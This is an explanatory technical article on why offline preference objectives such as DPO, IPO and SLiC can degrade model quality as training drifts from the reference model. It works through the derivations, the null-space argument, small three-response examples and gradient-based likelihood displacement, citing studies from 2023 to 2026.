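# Why offline preference objectives overoptimize without an explicit reward model

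## How preference data trains a model without a separate reward model

A language model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on human judgments of its answers. Usually, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. For several years, the standard way to use these comparisons was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model, a network that scores responses, and then adjust the language model so that its outputs score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its loss is about as simple as that of an ordinary classifier.

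DPO and related offline preference objectives are losses that train a model directly on a fixed set of compared responses. They are popular and take less compute than RLHF, the method they replaced, but they share one of its problems. If training moves the model far enough from where it started, its answers can get worse even while the loss keeps improving. In RLHF, an obvious cause is that the language model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Offline objectives have no separate reward model, but their answers can still get worse. The explanation starts with how these losses turn comparisons into a training signal.

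### From comparisons to rewards

Write x for a prompt, y for a response, and π(y|x) for the probability that a model π gives response y to prompt x. Each item in the dataset consists of a prompt, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l. Learning from such pairs requires some assumption about how people choose, and most work in this area uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 proposal from the statistics of paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

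P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Here it takes the difference between two responses' rewards and gives the probability that the higher-reward response is preferred. That probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when they differ by 1, and 95% when they differ by 3. DPO relies on the fact that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between rewards.

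People's choices do not really follow the Bradley-Terry model. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out that preferences can be cyclic (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) and that annotators differ in what they want. But offline objectives can go wrong even where the model holds exactly, and much of the theory assumes it does.

In RLHF, developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, which means they look for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. They do this by minimizing the average of −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) over the dataset.

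### The KL-regularized objective and its solution

Maximizing a reward with no other constraint would put all of the model's probability on the top-scoring response. The second stage of RLHF therefore charges a price for moving away from the reference model π_ref, the model from which training starts. For a single prompt, the objective is to maximize

Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

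The KL divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. It is an average over the outputs of π, the model in training, so the responses π produces most often count the most. The number β sets the weight of the KL penalty, and a larger β keeps π closer to its starting point.

This problem has an exact solution, which takes a few lines of algebra. Combine the two terms into one sum:

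−β Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) ) )

The quantity π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) is not a probability distribution, since it need not add up to one. Dividing it by its total, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β), makes it one:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

In terms of π_r, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so π_r maximizes the objective.

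Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 0.5. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the probabilities by 1, 2.7 and 1.6 and rescales them, which gives about 30%, 50% and 20%. With β = 0.1, the multipliers are 1, about 22,000 and about 148, and the response with the highest reward gets 99.5% of the probability.

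### Cancelling the normalizing constant

For a real language model nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible response. RLHF gets around this with reinforcement learning. DPO instead reads the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

so the optimal model reveals the reward function behind it, apart from a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in reward, and, as Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, set out, the unknown term then cancels:

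r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log( π_r(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_r(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )

Everything on the right is a probability that a language model can report for a given text. The last step is to put the model in training, π_θ, in the place of π_r, and to insert the result into the loss that RLHF uses to fit its reward model. What comes out is the DPO loss, the average over the dataset of

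−log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

The quantity β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) is the implicit reward of a response. It is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if less likely. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. At the start of training π_θ equals π_ref, so every margin is zero and the loss on each pair is log 2, or about 0.69.

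In the three-response example with β = 1, the implicit rewards of the second and first responses at the optimum are about 0.5 and −0.5, while their true rewards are 1 and 0. The implicit rewards differ from the true ones, but the margin of 1 is correct, and the comparisons can determine only the margin. With β = 0.1 the margin is again 1, but the odds of the second response against the first grow by a factor of about 22,000, compared with 2.7 when β = 1. With a small β, the probabilities must therefore change much more to produce the same margin.

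Unlike the RLHF objective, the DPO loss has no separate KL penalty, and β appears only as a multiplier inside the margin. The derivation also links the two methods only at their optima, not during training. It shows that the RLHF optimum for the fitted reward minimizes the DPO loss, but not that it is the only model that does.

### The general loss

DPO applies the function −log σ to the margin, but other functions can be used instead. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) write the loss for the whole family as the average of g(margin), where g is a convex function. They study DPO alongside identity preference optimization (IPO), which uses a squared loss, and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which uses a hinge loss.

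| Objective | g(m) | Loss at m = 0 | Loss at m = 1 | Loss at m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under DPO, a larger margin always lowers the loss, though by less and less. SLiC's loss is flat once the margin reaches 1. IPO sets a target for the margin, and its loss rises again when the margin exceeds that target. Azar and colleagues designed IPO that way because they argued that DPO's KL penalty has little effect when preferences are close to certain.

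Anyone comparing IPO results across papers should check how each one scales the target. Rafailov and colleagues multiply the difference between the two log-ratios by β and use a target of 1, so the target for the difference itself is 1/β. The original IPO paper, which writes τ for β, sets that target at 1/(2τ). At β = τ = 0.1, the target difference is 10 under the first convention and 5 under the second. An IPO run that Rafailov and colleagues label β = 0.1 would therefore be labeled τ = 0.05 in the original paper.

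### Where the responses come from

The data distribution μ, from which the compared responses came, matters as much as the reference model and the trained model, although only those two appear in the formulas. Theorists often assume that μ and π_ref are the same. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, for instance, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) assume that both responses in every pair are sampled from the reference model. In practice the two distributions often differ. Barla and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset whose responses come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4. A developer who trains a small open model on it cannot compute μ, because they have no access to the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to those responses. Many developers narrow the gap by first fine-tuning the model on the chosen responses, which moves π_ref closer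 to μ without making them equal.

The data distribution determines which responses appear in the loss. For each of these responses, the loss uses the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. Training never samples from the trained model, so the loss evaluates it only on responses already in the dataset, even though users see only the responses it generates.

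### The decline to be explained

Overoptimization occurs when a model's true quality falls while the quantity being optimized keeps improving. The term comes from RLHF, where Gao, Schulman and Hilton documented in 2023 that the reward model's score keeps rising while a more trustworthy measure of quality peaks and then drops. For an offline objective, the quantity being optimized is the loss on the comparisons.

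The central evidence that offline objectives overoptimize comes from Rafailov and colleagues. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 comparisons from the TL;DR dataset, the three losses in the table and seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out prompts. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence from the reference model increased. They also rose and fell within single runs. With weak regularization, most runs reached their best win rate within the first quarter of one pass through the data, then declined as the KL divergence kept growing. At a batch size of 128, that quarter is about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. The 1B models deteriorated soonest, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

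Rafailov and colleagues also checked whether models with higher implicit-reward accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, write better summaries. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy had little or no relation to win rate. For IPO, the relation was weakly positive, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it vanished among models of the same size. Training loss predicted win rate no better than accuracy did.

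Those results date from 2024 and come from models that were modest even then. The same study found a similar trade-off between KL divergence and win rate with DPO and SLiC on Gemma2-2b, using Anthropic's dialogue data. On summarization with β = 0.01, *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) found that earlier offline methods still overoptimized, except for χPO, a variant of DPO that Huang and colleagues designed to penalize drift more heavily. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with DPO for one epoch at seven values of β between 0.2 and 0.002. Its average score on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering was best near β = 0.02, fell sharply below that, and was close to zero at 0.002. Their learning rate was twenty times that of the Pythia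 runs, which may have made the collapse steeper.

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate and β on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At 4 billion parameters, the models trained with the best and worst settings differed by about 295 Elo points, which means the best would win an estimated 84.5% of direct comparisons with the worst. The worst settings made the model worse than its starting checkpoint. These results support the claim that weak regularization or badly chosen settings can substantially harm a model. Because they compare finished runs, they do not show that quality peaks in the first quarter of an epoch, and the Pythia runs remain the better evidence for that claim.

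### Overoptimization or overfitting?

Researchers disagree about whether overoptimization in DPO is ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on the comparisons in its training set but badly on new comparisons from the same source.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that reward overoptimization happens when a model explores during reinforcement learning and finds responses that the reward model overrates. They say DPO avoids this problem because it neither explores nor uses a reward model, and that what others call overoptimization in DPO is overfitting to the training data. In their experiments, DPO beat its starting model, Alpaca-7B, in 66% of comparisons, and beat a model that had overoptimized under reinforcement learning in 62%.

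Huang and colleagues instead attribute overoptimization to poor coverage, where coverage means how well the data distribution samples the responses that a given model would produce. If the dataset lacks some of these responses, the model cannot learn what would happen if it chose them, and more comparisons of the responses already in the dataset would not help. They cite online methods, which reduce overoptimization by collecting new judgments during training. But new judgments also add data, which would reduce overfitting too, so this is weaker evidence for coverage than it seems.

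The drop in quality a quarter of the way through the first pass over a dataset cannot come from repeated study of the same examples, because every comparison is still new to the model when it comes up. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) also notes that it can help to stop DPO very early, "far from any evidence of overfitting". The paper's explanation is that DPO and RLHF aim at the same ideal model, but lowering the DPO loss along the way does not necessarily raise the win rate.

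Barla and colleagues warn that stopping training when the loss on held-out comparisons starts to rise is unreliable, although this rule should work if overfitting were the main problem. Mahadik and colleagues measured a related problem, choosing between finished runs. They scored each choice from 0 for the best available setting to 1 for the worst. Choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss scored an average of 0.62 on chat benchmarks, and for the smallest model it selected the worst setting. This result is partly an artifact, because β enters the loss and makes values at different β hard to compare. But even at a fixed β, the rank correlation between low validation loss and overall benchmark performance varied from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes.

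Part of the dispute is over what "reward overoptimization" means. If it means exploiting a separate reward model, then DPO cannot suffer from it, and Dai and colleagues are right by definition. But overfitting is a poor explanation for DPO's early decline, even if it adds to the damage in longer runs. The win rates that Dai and colleagues report don't settle the matter, because beating an overoptimized rival does not show what limits DPO. The appendix where they make their case also lists a tendency to favor responses from outside the training distribution as one of DPO's known weaknesses. Poor generalization between sets of comparisons from the same source does not explain that tendency.

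## Why the loss leaves responses outside the data undetermined

A preference dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the responses a language model could write, and the loss leaves out all the rest. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline of their Pythia models to this gap. They argue that many different models minimize the loss equally well, and that some of them put most of their probability on responses nobody has compared. They adapted the argument from *Contrastive Preference Learning* by Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), which is about robot control and uses short sequences of actions instead of responses.

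### Comparisons as rows of a matrix

A model can be represented by a vector d with one entry, log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), for every possible pair of prompt x and response y. A comparison can be represented by a vector q of the same length, with +1 at the chosen response, −1 at the rejected response and 0 everywhere else. The dot product q · d is then the chosen response's entry in d minus the rejected one's. Multiplied by β, this is the margin, so the loss is the average of g(β q · d) over the comparisons. Stacking the q vectors gives a matrix Q with one row per comparison and one column per prompt-response pair. With DPO's choice of g, minimizing the loss is a logistic regression in which Q is the data and d holds the unknown coefficients.

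A regression with more unknowns than observations usually has no unique solution, and this one has far more unknowns. In the Pythia runs, Q had 92,000 rows, one per observation. If a model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes), a single prompt has about 10^235 possible 50-token responses, and Q needs a column for each.

The null space of Q is the set of changes u for which Qu = 0. Adding such a change to the log-probabilities alters no margin, so the loss stays the same. This is true for DPO, IPO and SLiC at every value of β, because g and β act only on the margins.

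The changed model's probabilities must still add up to one, which rules out some of these changes. A reward model's scores can all rise by the same constant, but a model's log-probabilities cannot. Hejna and colleagues initially present this constraint as an advantage of training a model directly. However, their analysis of finite datasets shows that the probabilities of some responses can still fall while those of others rise to make up the difference.

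Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, the loss has infinitely many minima that put probability on responses outside the data. The null space must contain a nonzero change that affects only responses in the dataset, and every prompt must have at least one response outside the data. They start from any minimum and apply a change from the null space that lowers the probability of at least one response in the dataset. For each prompt, they then adjust the probability of one response outside the data until the probabilities add up to one again. Neither step changes any margin, so the result is still a minimum.

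### Comparisons as a graph

A graph makes the null space easier to picture. Each response to a prompt is a dot, and a line joins any two responses that someone has compared. A change belongs to the null space exactly when, for every line, it shifts the log-probabilities of the two joined responses by the same amount. All the responses in a connected group must therefore shift by the same amount. Separate groups can shift independently, and so can any response with no lines.

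Suppose the responses in one group have a total probability of P, and we multiply each of their probabilities by the same number M, between 0 and 1/P. The ratios within the group stay the same, so the margins do too. If the prompt has no other group, the responses outside the data must make up the remaining 1 − MP, which can be divided among them in any way. With several groups, some of the lost probability can go to another group instead. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, had already pointed out that a common multiplier on both responses in a pair cancels out of the DPO loss. They added that IPO has the same problem, since it controls the ratio between two responses but not how close either one stays to the reference model.

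The graph also shows which new data would help. If annotators compare every pair among four responses to a prompt, they make six comparisons but form only one group. Those comparisons can determine three ratios, but not the common multiplier. A thousand more judgments of the same four responses would make the ratios more accurate and still leave the multiplier undetermined. Huang and colleagues made the same point about coverage. A new response joins the group only when annotators compare it with one already there, and linking N responses takes at least N − 1 comparisons.

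Real preference data fall far short of that. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes the comparisons used for language models as "extremely sparse", unlike those in a public arena, which compares the same few models repeatedly. For many prompts, the whole graph is a single edge between two responses. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) identify connectivity as one of two factors that determine how much data it takes to learn Bradley-Terry scores. Even with unlimited data, they guarantee recovery of people's preferences only for the pairs that the data distribution compares.

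### Three models with the same loss

A prompt with three possible responses shows the problem. The reference model gives each response a probability of 1/3. The dataset contains one comparison, in which y₁ beats y₂, so y₃ does not appear in the data. We train the policy with IPO at β = 1, using the scale of the original IPO paper, where the target margin is 1/2.

The loss is zero whenever log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) = 1/2, or in other words whenever y₁ is about 1.65 times as likely as y₂. All three of these models meet that condition:

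| | Probabilities of y₁, y₂, y₃ | Implicit rewards of y₁, y₂, y₃ | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.62, 0.38, 0 | 0.62, 0.12, −∞ | 0.44 |
| Model B | 0.415, 0.252, 0.333 | 0.22, −0.28, 0 | 0.02 |
| Model C | 0.062, 0.038, 0.9 | −1.68, −2.18, 0.99 | 0.71 |

Multiplying the first two probabilities of model A by 2/3 gives model B, and multiplying them by 1/10 gives model C. Model B is almost as close to the reference model as a zero-loss model can be. Model C gives the chosen response 6% of the time, compared with 33% before training, and gives y₃ 90% of the time. Model C is useless if y₃ is gibberish and the best of the three if y₃ is an excellent answer, but its loss is zero in either case.

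*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions against treating a score learned from comparisons as an absolute measure of quality. In the table, the implicit reward of the same chosen response is 0.62, 0.22 or −1.68, depending on the model. An implicit reward is a log-probability ratio, so if its level is arbitrary, so is the probability of the response.

The objective from which IPO's loss is derived constrains y₃ much more tightly than the loss does. In that objective, a response's reward is its average chance of beating a response drawn from the data distribution, and the KL penalty covers all three responses. If the data distribution is split evenly between y₁ and y₂, and a response ties with itself, the rewards of y₁ and y₂ are 3/4 and 1/4. The reward of y₃ is unknown but must lie between 0 and 1. At the optimum, each response's probability is proportional to e raised to its reward,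 so y₃ should get 23% if it would lose every comparison and 44% if it would win every one. The loss allows anything from zero to almost 100%, because turning the objective into a loss on pairs from the dataset removed the penalty that should have kept y₃ near its starting probability.

### What the IPO paper proves

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove that the IPO loss has a single minimum if the data distribution and the reference model give positive probability to exactly the same responses. Their Theorem 2 also considers only trained models that give positive probability to exactly those responses. With these restrictions, the theorem does not contradict the example.

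Their proof closely matches the graph picture. They write the model as a softmax, which assigns each response a number called a logit, exponentiates the logits and rescales the results to add up to one. The loss is then a sum of squared differences between logits, weighted by how often each pair comes up, plus linear and constant terms. If every pair can come up, the graph has a line between every two responses. The only way to change the logits without changing their differences is then to add the same amount to all of them, and rescaling cancels that change, so the minimum is unique.

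In Appendix A.2 of the same paper, Azar and colleagues drop the assumption. They take three responses, a uniform reference model and a data distribution that covers only two of the responses, and they find infinitely many minima. The three models in the table are among these minima. Azar and colleagues attribute the result to the data supplying too few constraints, and Rafailov and colleagues argue the same.

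A language model cannot meet the theorem's assumption in practice, because the reference model gives every string of tokens a nonzero probability and no dataset covers every string. Theorem 2 also concerns the loss averaged over the whole data distribution. Even if that distribution covered every response, a finite sample from it would leave most responses without any comparisons.

Azar and colleagues' experiment with three responses is not evidence that IPO controls responses outside the data. They report that DPO ignores the reference model, while under IPO the probability of the unobserved response, y_c, depends on the strength of regularization. But the dataset they print has only two entries: y_a beats y_b, and y_b beats y_a. Their model has one logit per response, and y_c's logit cancels out of both losses, so neither loss could have trained it. The printed dataset is probably a mistake.

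### Checking the premises

Any dataset meets the first condition of Rafailov and colleagues' proposition, the one about the null space. Take the change that lowers the log-probability of every response in the dataset by 1 and leaves all others alone. Each row of Q has one +1 and one −1, both at responses in the dataset, so the two effects cancel. A single comparison is enough, as the IPO example shows. Rafailov and colleagues call this condition harder to meet than the second and suggest conflicting preferences as a way to meet it. They say the second is usually trivial, because nobody sees every response to a prompt. Lowering all the responses in the dataset together also closes a small gap in the proof. A change that lowers one response might raise others so far that the total probability exceeds one, and then no adjustment of a response outside the dataset can repair it. Lowering them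 all avoids this because it always leaves some probability to add to outside responses.

The paper's example has two comparisons, y₁ beats y₂ and y₂ beats y₁, and an unseen response y₃. The second row of Q is the first with its signs reversed, so it doesn't change the null space. The conflict matters because the proposition starts from a minimum, and DPO has a finite minimum only when labels conflict, either directly or around a cycle. IPO and SLiC always have a finite minimum.

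Hejna and colleagues show how conflicting preferences affect the minimum of their loss. If y₁ wins c₁ times and y₂ wins c₂ times, the minimum occurs when α log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) = log(c₁/c₂), where α corresponds to β. With three wins to one and α = 1, y₁ must be three times as likely as y₂. The probabilities (0.75, 0.25, 0) for y₁, y₂ and a response outside the data satisfy this, and so do (0.03, 0.01, 0.96). If y₂ never wins, the required ratio is infinite.

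Rafailov and colleagues also list (0, 0, 1) as a minimum for their two conflicting comparisons, but strictly it is only a limit. When both compared responses have zero probability, the margin is undefined because it is the difference between two infinite quantities. As the probabilities approach (0, 0, 1), the average loss stays at its minimum of 0.69 if y₁ and y₂ are equally likely, but at 0.84 if y₁ is three times as likely as y₂. A softmax also never assigns exactly zero probability. This barely affects their argument, since (0.0001, 0.0001, 0.9998) is a proper distribution with exactly the minimum loss.

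When no labels conflict, DPO has no finite minimum, but probability can still move to responses outside the data. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) study datasets in which no response appears in more than one pair, using a model with a separate parameter for each response. They show that the DPO loss approaches its lowest value whenever the probability of every rejected response goes to zero and every chosen response keeps some positive probability, however small. Nearly all the probability can then be on responses outside the data.

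For example, suppose the reference model is uniform over three responses and β = 1. A model that assigns probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) to y₁, y₂ and y₃ has a DPO loss of about 0.010 on the comparison "y₁ beats y₂". A model that assigns (0.001, 0.000001, 0.998999) has a loss of about 0.001. The second model's loss is about a tenth of the first model's, even though it gives the chosen response only once in a thousand attempts.

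Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) give a similar example in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* After one comparison between the first two of three responses, DPO can end with probabilities (0.1, 0, 0.9). Their reference model gives the third response a probability of exactly zero, which they use to show that PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm usually used in RLHF, could never produce the same result. This contrast with PPO is weaker than it looks, because a real reference model never assigns exact zeros. The problem with the DPO loss also arises with a uniform reference model, which assigns no zeros.

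A more serious objection is that all these arguments treat the probability of each response as something training can set independently. A neural network uses the same parameters for every response, so it may be unable to lower the probabilities of one pair of responses and raise that of an arbitrary piece of text without changing much else. Fisch and colleagues reply that models have billions of parameters and far fewer comparisons to fit. This probably gives them a great deal of freedom, but it does not show that a network can reach any particular bad solution. Training also starts from the reference model, which is usually sensible.

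### Putting the missing constraint back

If the freedom comes from missing links between responses, adding the links should remove it. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, tested this by splitting the DPO loss into two parts that together have the same gradient. The first part uses the labels and raises the log-probability of responses that win more often than they lose. The second part is half the average, over pairs of responses, of

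KL( ½ ‖ σ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) )

where r is the implicit reward and the KL divergence compares two coin flips, one fair and one with the model's predicted preference as its chance of heads. It is zero when the two implicit rewards are equal, so it pulls the responses in each pair towards a common ratio to the reference model.

This second part needs no labels, so it can include responses that nobody has judged. Ordinary DPO computes it only on pairs from the dataset. Guo and colleagues instead average it over a distribution that covers every response, which connects every pair of dots in the graph. They prove that any optimum of the new loss gives all responses outside the data the same ratio of trained to reference probability. Responses with a winning record get a higher ratio, and those with a losing record get a lower one.

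In the three-response example, the ratio for y₃ would have to lie between those for y₂ and y₁. Model A fails because its ratio for y₃ is zero, below both others, and Model C fails because its ratio is 2.7, above both. Model B has the right order, with ratios of about 1.25 for y₁, 0.76 for y₂ and 1 for y₃.

An optimum exists only if the second part has enough weight, and nobody can compute the full average for a language model. Guo and colleagues therefore treat all responses outside the data as one large response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the responses in the data. The common multiplier M leaves this probability undetermined. They report that their method reduces the problem in practice and performs as well as DPO or better.

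Hejna and colleagues used a simpler method, multiplying the rejected response's log-probability by a number λ between 0 and 1 before subtracting it from the chosen response's log-probability. Multiplying both probabilities by M then changes the difference by (1 − λ) log M, whereas without this weighting the difference stays the same. Lowering both probabilities by the same factor therefore raises the loss. This method worked best among the regularizers they tried, though they tested it on robot tasks and not on language.

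These repairs are good evidence that the missing links cause the freedom, but weaker evidence that the freedom causes overoptimization, because a new term in the loss also changes the path of training. The null space depends only on which responses appear together in comparisons, so in the Pythia study it was the same for every loss, value of β and model size, yet the decline varied with all three. The null space can therefore explain how a model could get worse without any rise in the loss, but not why only some models did.

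The probabilities of responses outside the data depend on which permitted solution training reaches. Xu and colleagues saw DPO move towards a bad solution in a small test with eight prompts and eight possible responses to each. The probability of one response outside the data rose from 0.11 to 0.23. The loss did not require that increase, so its cause must lie in how training changes the model's probabilities.

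## Where probability goes during training

The DPO loss does not determine the probabilities of responses outside the preference data, so those probabilities depend on the training process. Developers train language models by gradient descent. They compute the gradient, which measures how each parameter affects the loss, move every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. The gradient of the DPO loss therefore determines which responses gain or lose probability, including those outside the data.

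### The DPO gradient

For a single comparison with margin m, the loss is −log σ(m). Its derivative with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference model's probabilities are constants, so the chain rule gives

∇ loss = −β σ(−m) × [ ∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x) ]

The bracket sets the direction of the update, in which gradient descent raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with equal weight on the two. The

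 factor in front scales this update. It is β/2 at the start, when the margin is zero, and falls to 0.27β at a margin of 1 and 0.05β at a margin of 3. It never reaches zero, so DPO keeps updating the model however well it already separates the two responses.

A smaller β also lets the push go further, since the probabilities must change more to produce the same margin. The gradient is multiplied by β, so a smaller β also shrinks it, but optimizers such as RMSProp, which the Pythia runs used, rescale their steps and largely cancel this. The path of training could therefore explain why weakly regularized models declined most, which the null space could not.

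IPO and SLiC have the same bracket and differ only in the factor, which drops to zero when the margin reaches its target.

### One step with free logits

The simplest model to train has a separate logit for every response. Subtracting the gradient of the rejected response's log-probability from that of the chosen response then gives +1 for the chosen logit, −1 for the rejected logit and 0 for all the others, because the normalizing terms cancel.

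Suppose the chosen response starts at 10% probability, the rejected one at 60% and an unseen one at 30%. Raising the chosen response's logit by 0.5 and lowering the rejected one's by 0.5 multiplies their probabilities by 1.65 and 0.61 before normalization, which gives 16.5%, 36.4% and 30%. These add up to 83%, and rescaling them gives about 20%, 44% and 36%. The unseen response gains six percentage points, although the data contain no evidence for it, because the rejected response was more likely than the chosen one and the step therefore removed more probability than it added. If the chosen and rejected responses swap starting probabilities, the same step lowers the unseen response to 22%.

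The chosen response's probability cannot fall here, because only its logit rises. If training continues from the first starting point, the unseen response peaks at 38%, when the other two are equally likely, and then declines as the chosen response approaches 100%. IPO also behaves well in this setup. From the uniform start in the earlier three-response example, it stops at about 42%, 25% and 33%, which is almost exactly model B. Its loss also allows model C, but gradient descent on free logits never gets close to it.

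In this model, likelihood displacement therefore requires several comparisons on the same prompt. Suppose y₁ starts at 10% and wins one comparison, y₂ starts at 80% and wins three, and four other responses start at 2.5% each and lose one apiece. If each comparison raises the winner's logit by 0.5 and lowers the loser's by 0.5, y₁ falls to about 4% because y₂'s logit rises three times as much. But many prompts in real datasets have only one comparison, so most displacement probably occurs because a neural network uses the same parameters for every response, which the free-logit model leaves out.

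### What shared parameters change

Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the network's parameters. After one small step, the changes in log-probability are proportional to

chosen: ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

rejected: g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²

*Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives the corresponding changes in probability. The chosen response falls whenever g_w · g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖², which requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be longer. For example, with g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 0.5), the chosen response changes by −1 and the rejected one by −2.25. The loss still improves because the rejected response falls further.

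The gap between the two log-probabilities always grows, by ‖g_w − g_l‖². Jian and colleagues also claim, incorrectly, that the gap between the plain probabilities can never shrink. In the example just given, if the chosen response has a probability of 50% and the rejected one 10%, the chosen response loses more than twice as many percentage points as the rejected one, so the gap shrinks. Their proof uses an inequality that is reversed when the gradients are aligned.

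In their DPO run on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the chosen response's log-probability rose slowly and then fell, while the rejected response's fell throughout. The quantity ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l went from positive to negative over the run, as the formula for the chosen response predicts.

### Similar responses

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), who coined the term "likelihood displacement", studied what makes the gradients of two responses align. They used the smallest case they could find, in which each prompt states an opinion and asks whether the model agrees, and each answer is one token. After an epoch of fine-tuning on the preferred answers, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

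| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and "No" with a leading space |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", and other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
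| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", and other forms of "sure" |

Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, multi-token responses, large datasets or the initial fine-tuning. This experiment uses one prompt and one-token responses, and Razin and colleagues got similar results without the initial fine-tuning, so none of these factors is necessary for displacement. They also got similar results with IPO.

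The explanation starts with how a language model computes logits. The network turns the prompt into a vector h, the hidden embedding, and each token has its own vector, called its unembedding. A token's logit is the inner product of h and that token's unembedding. Training on one comparison moves h in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's, which changes the logit of every token in the vocabulary.

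A made-up example with one-dimensional vectors shows how training on a preference for "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. Suppose the unembeddings measure negativity, with "No" at 1, "Never" at 2 and "Yes" at −1. The chosen minus the rejected unembedding is 1 − 2 = −1, so training makes h less negative. A step of size 1 changes the logits of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −1, −2 and +1. If their probabilities were 80%, 10% and 10%, they become about 51%, 2% and 47%. The ratio of "No" to "Never" rises from 8 to about 22, but "Yes" gains the probability that both lose. In a real network, training also updates the unembeddings, which raises the chosen token's logit as it would if the logits were free parameters, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

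For longer responses, Razin and colleagues sum the hidden embeddings of each response, giving H_w for the chosen response and H_l for the rejected one. They call H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖² the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It has the same form as the condition for the chosen response's probability to fall, with embeddings in place of gradients. The theory behind the score treats hidden embeddings as free parameters, which they are not, so the score needed testing on real networks.

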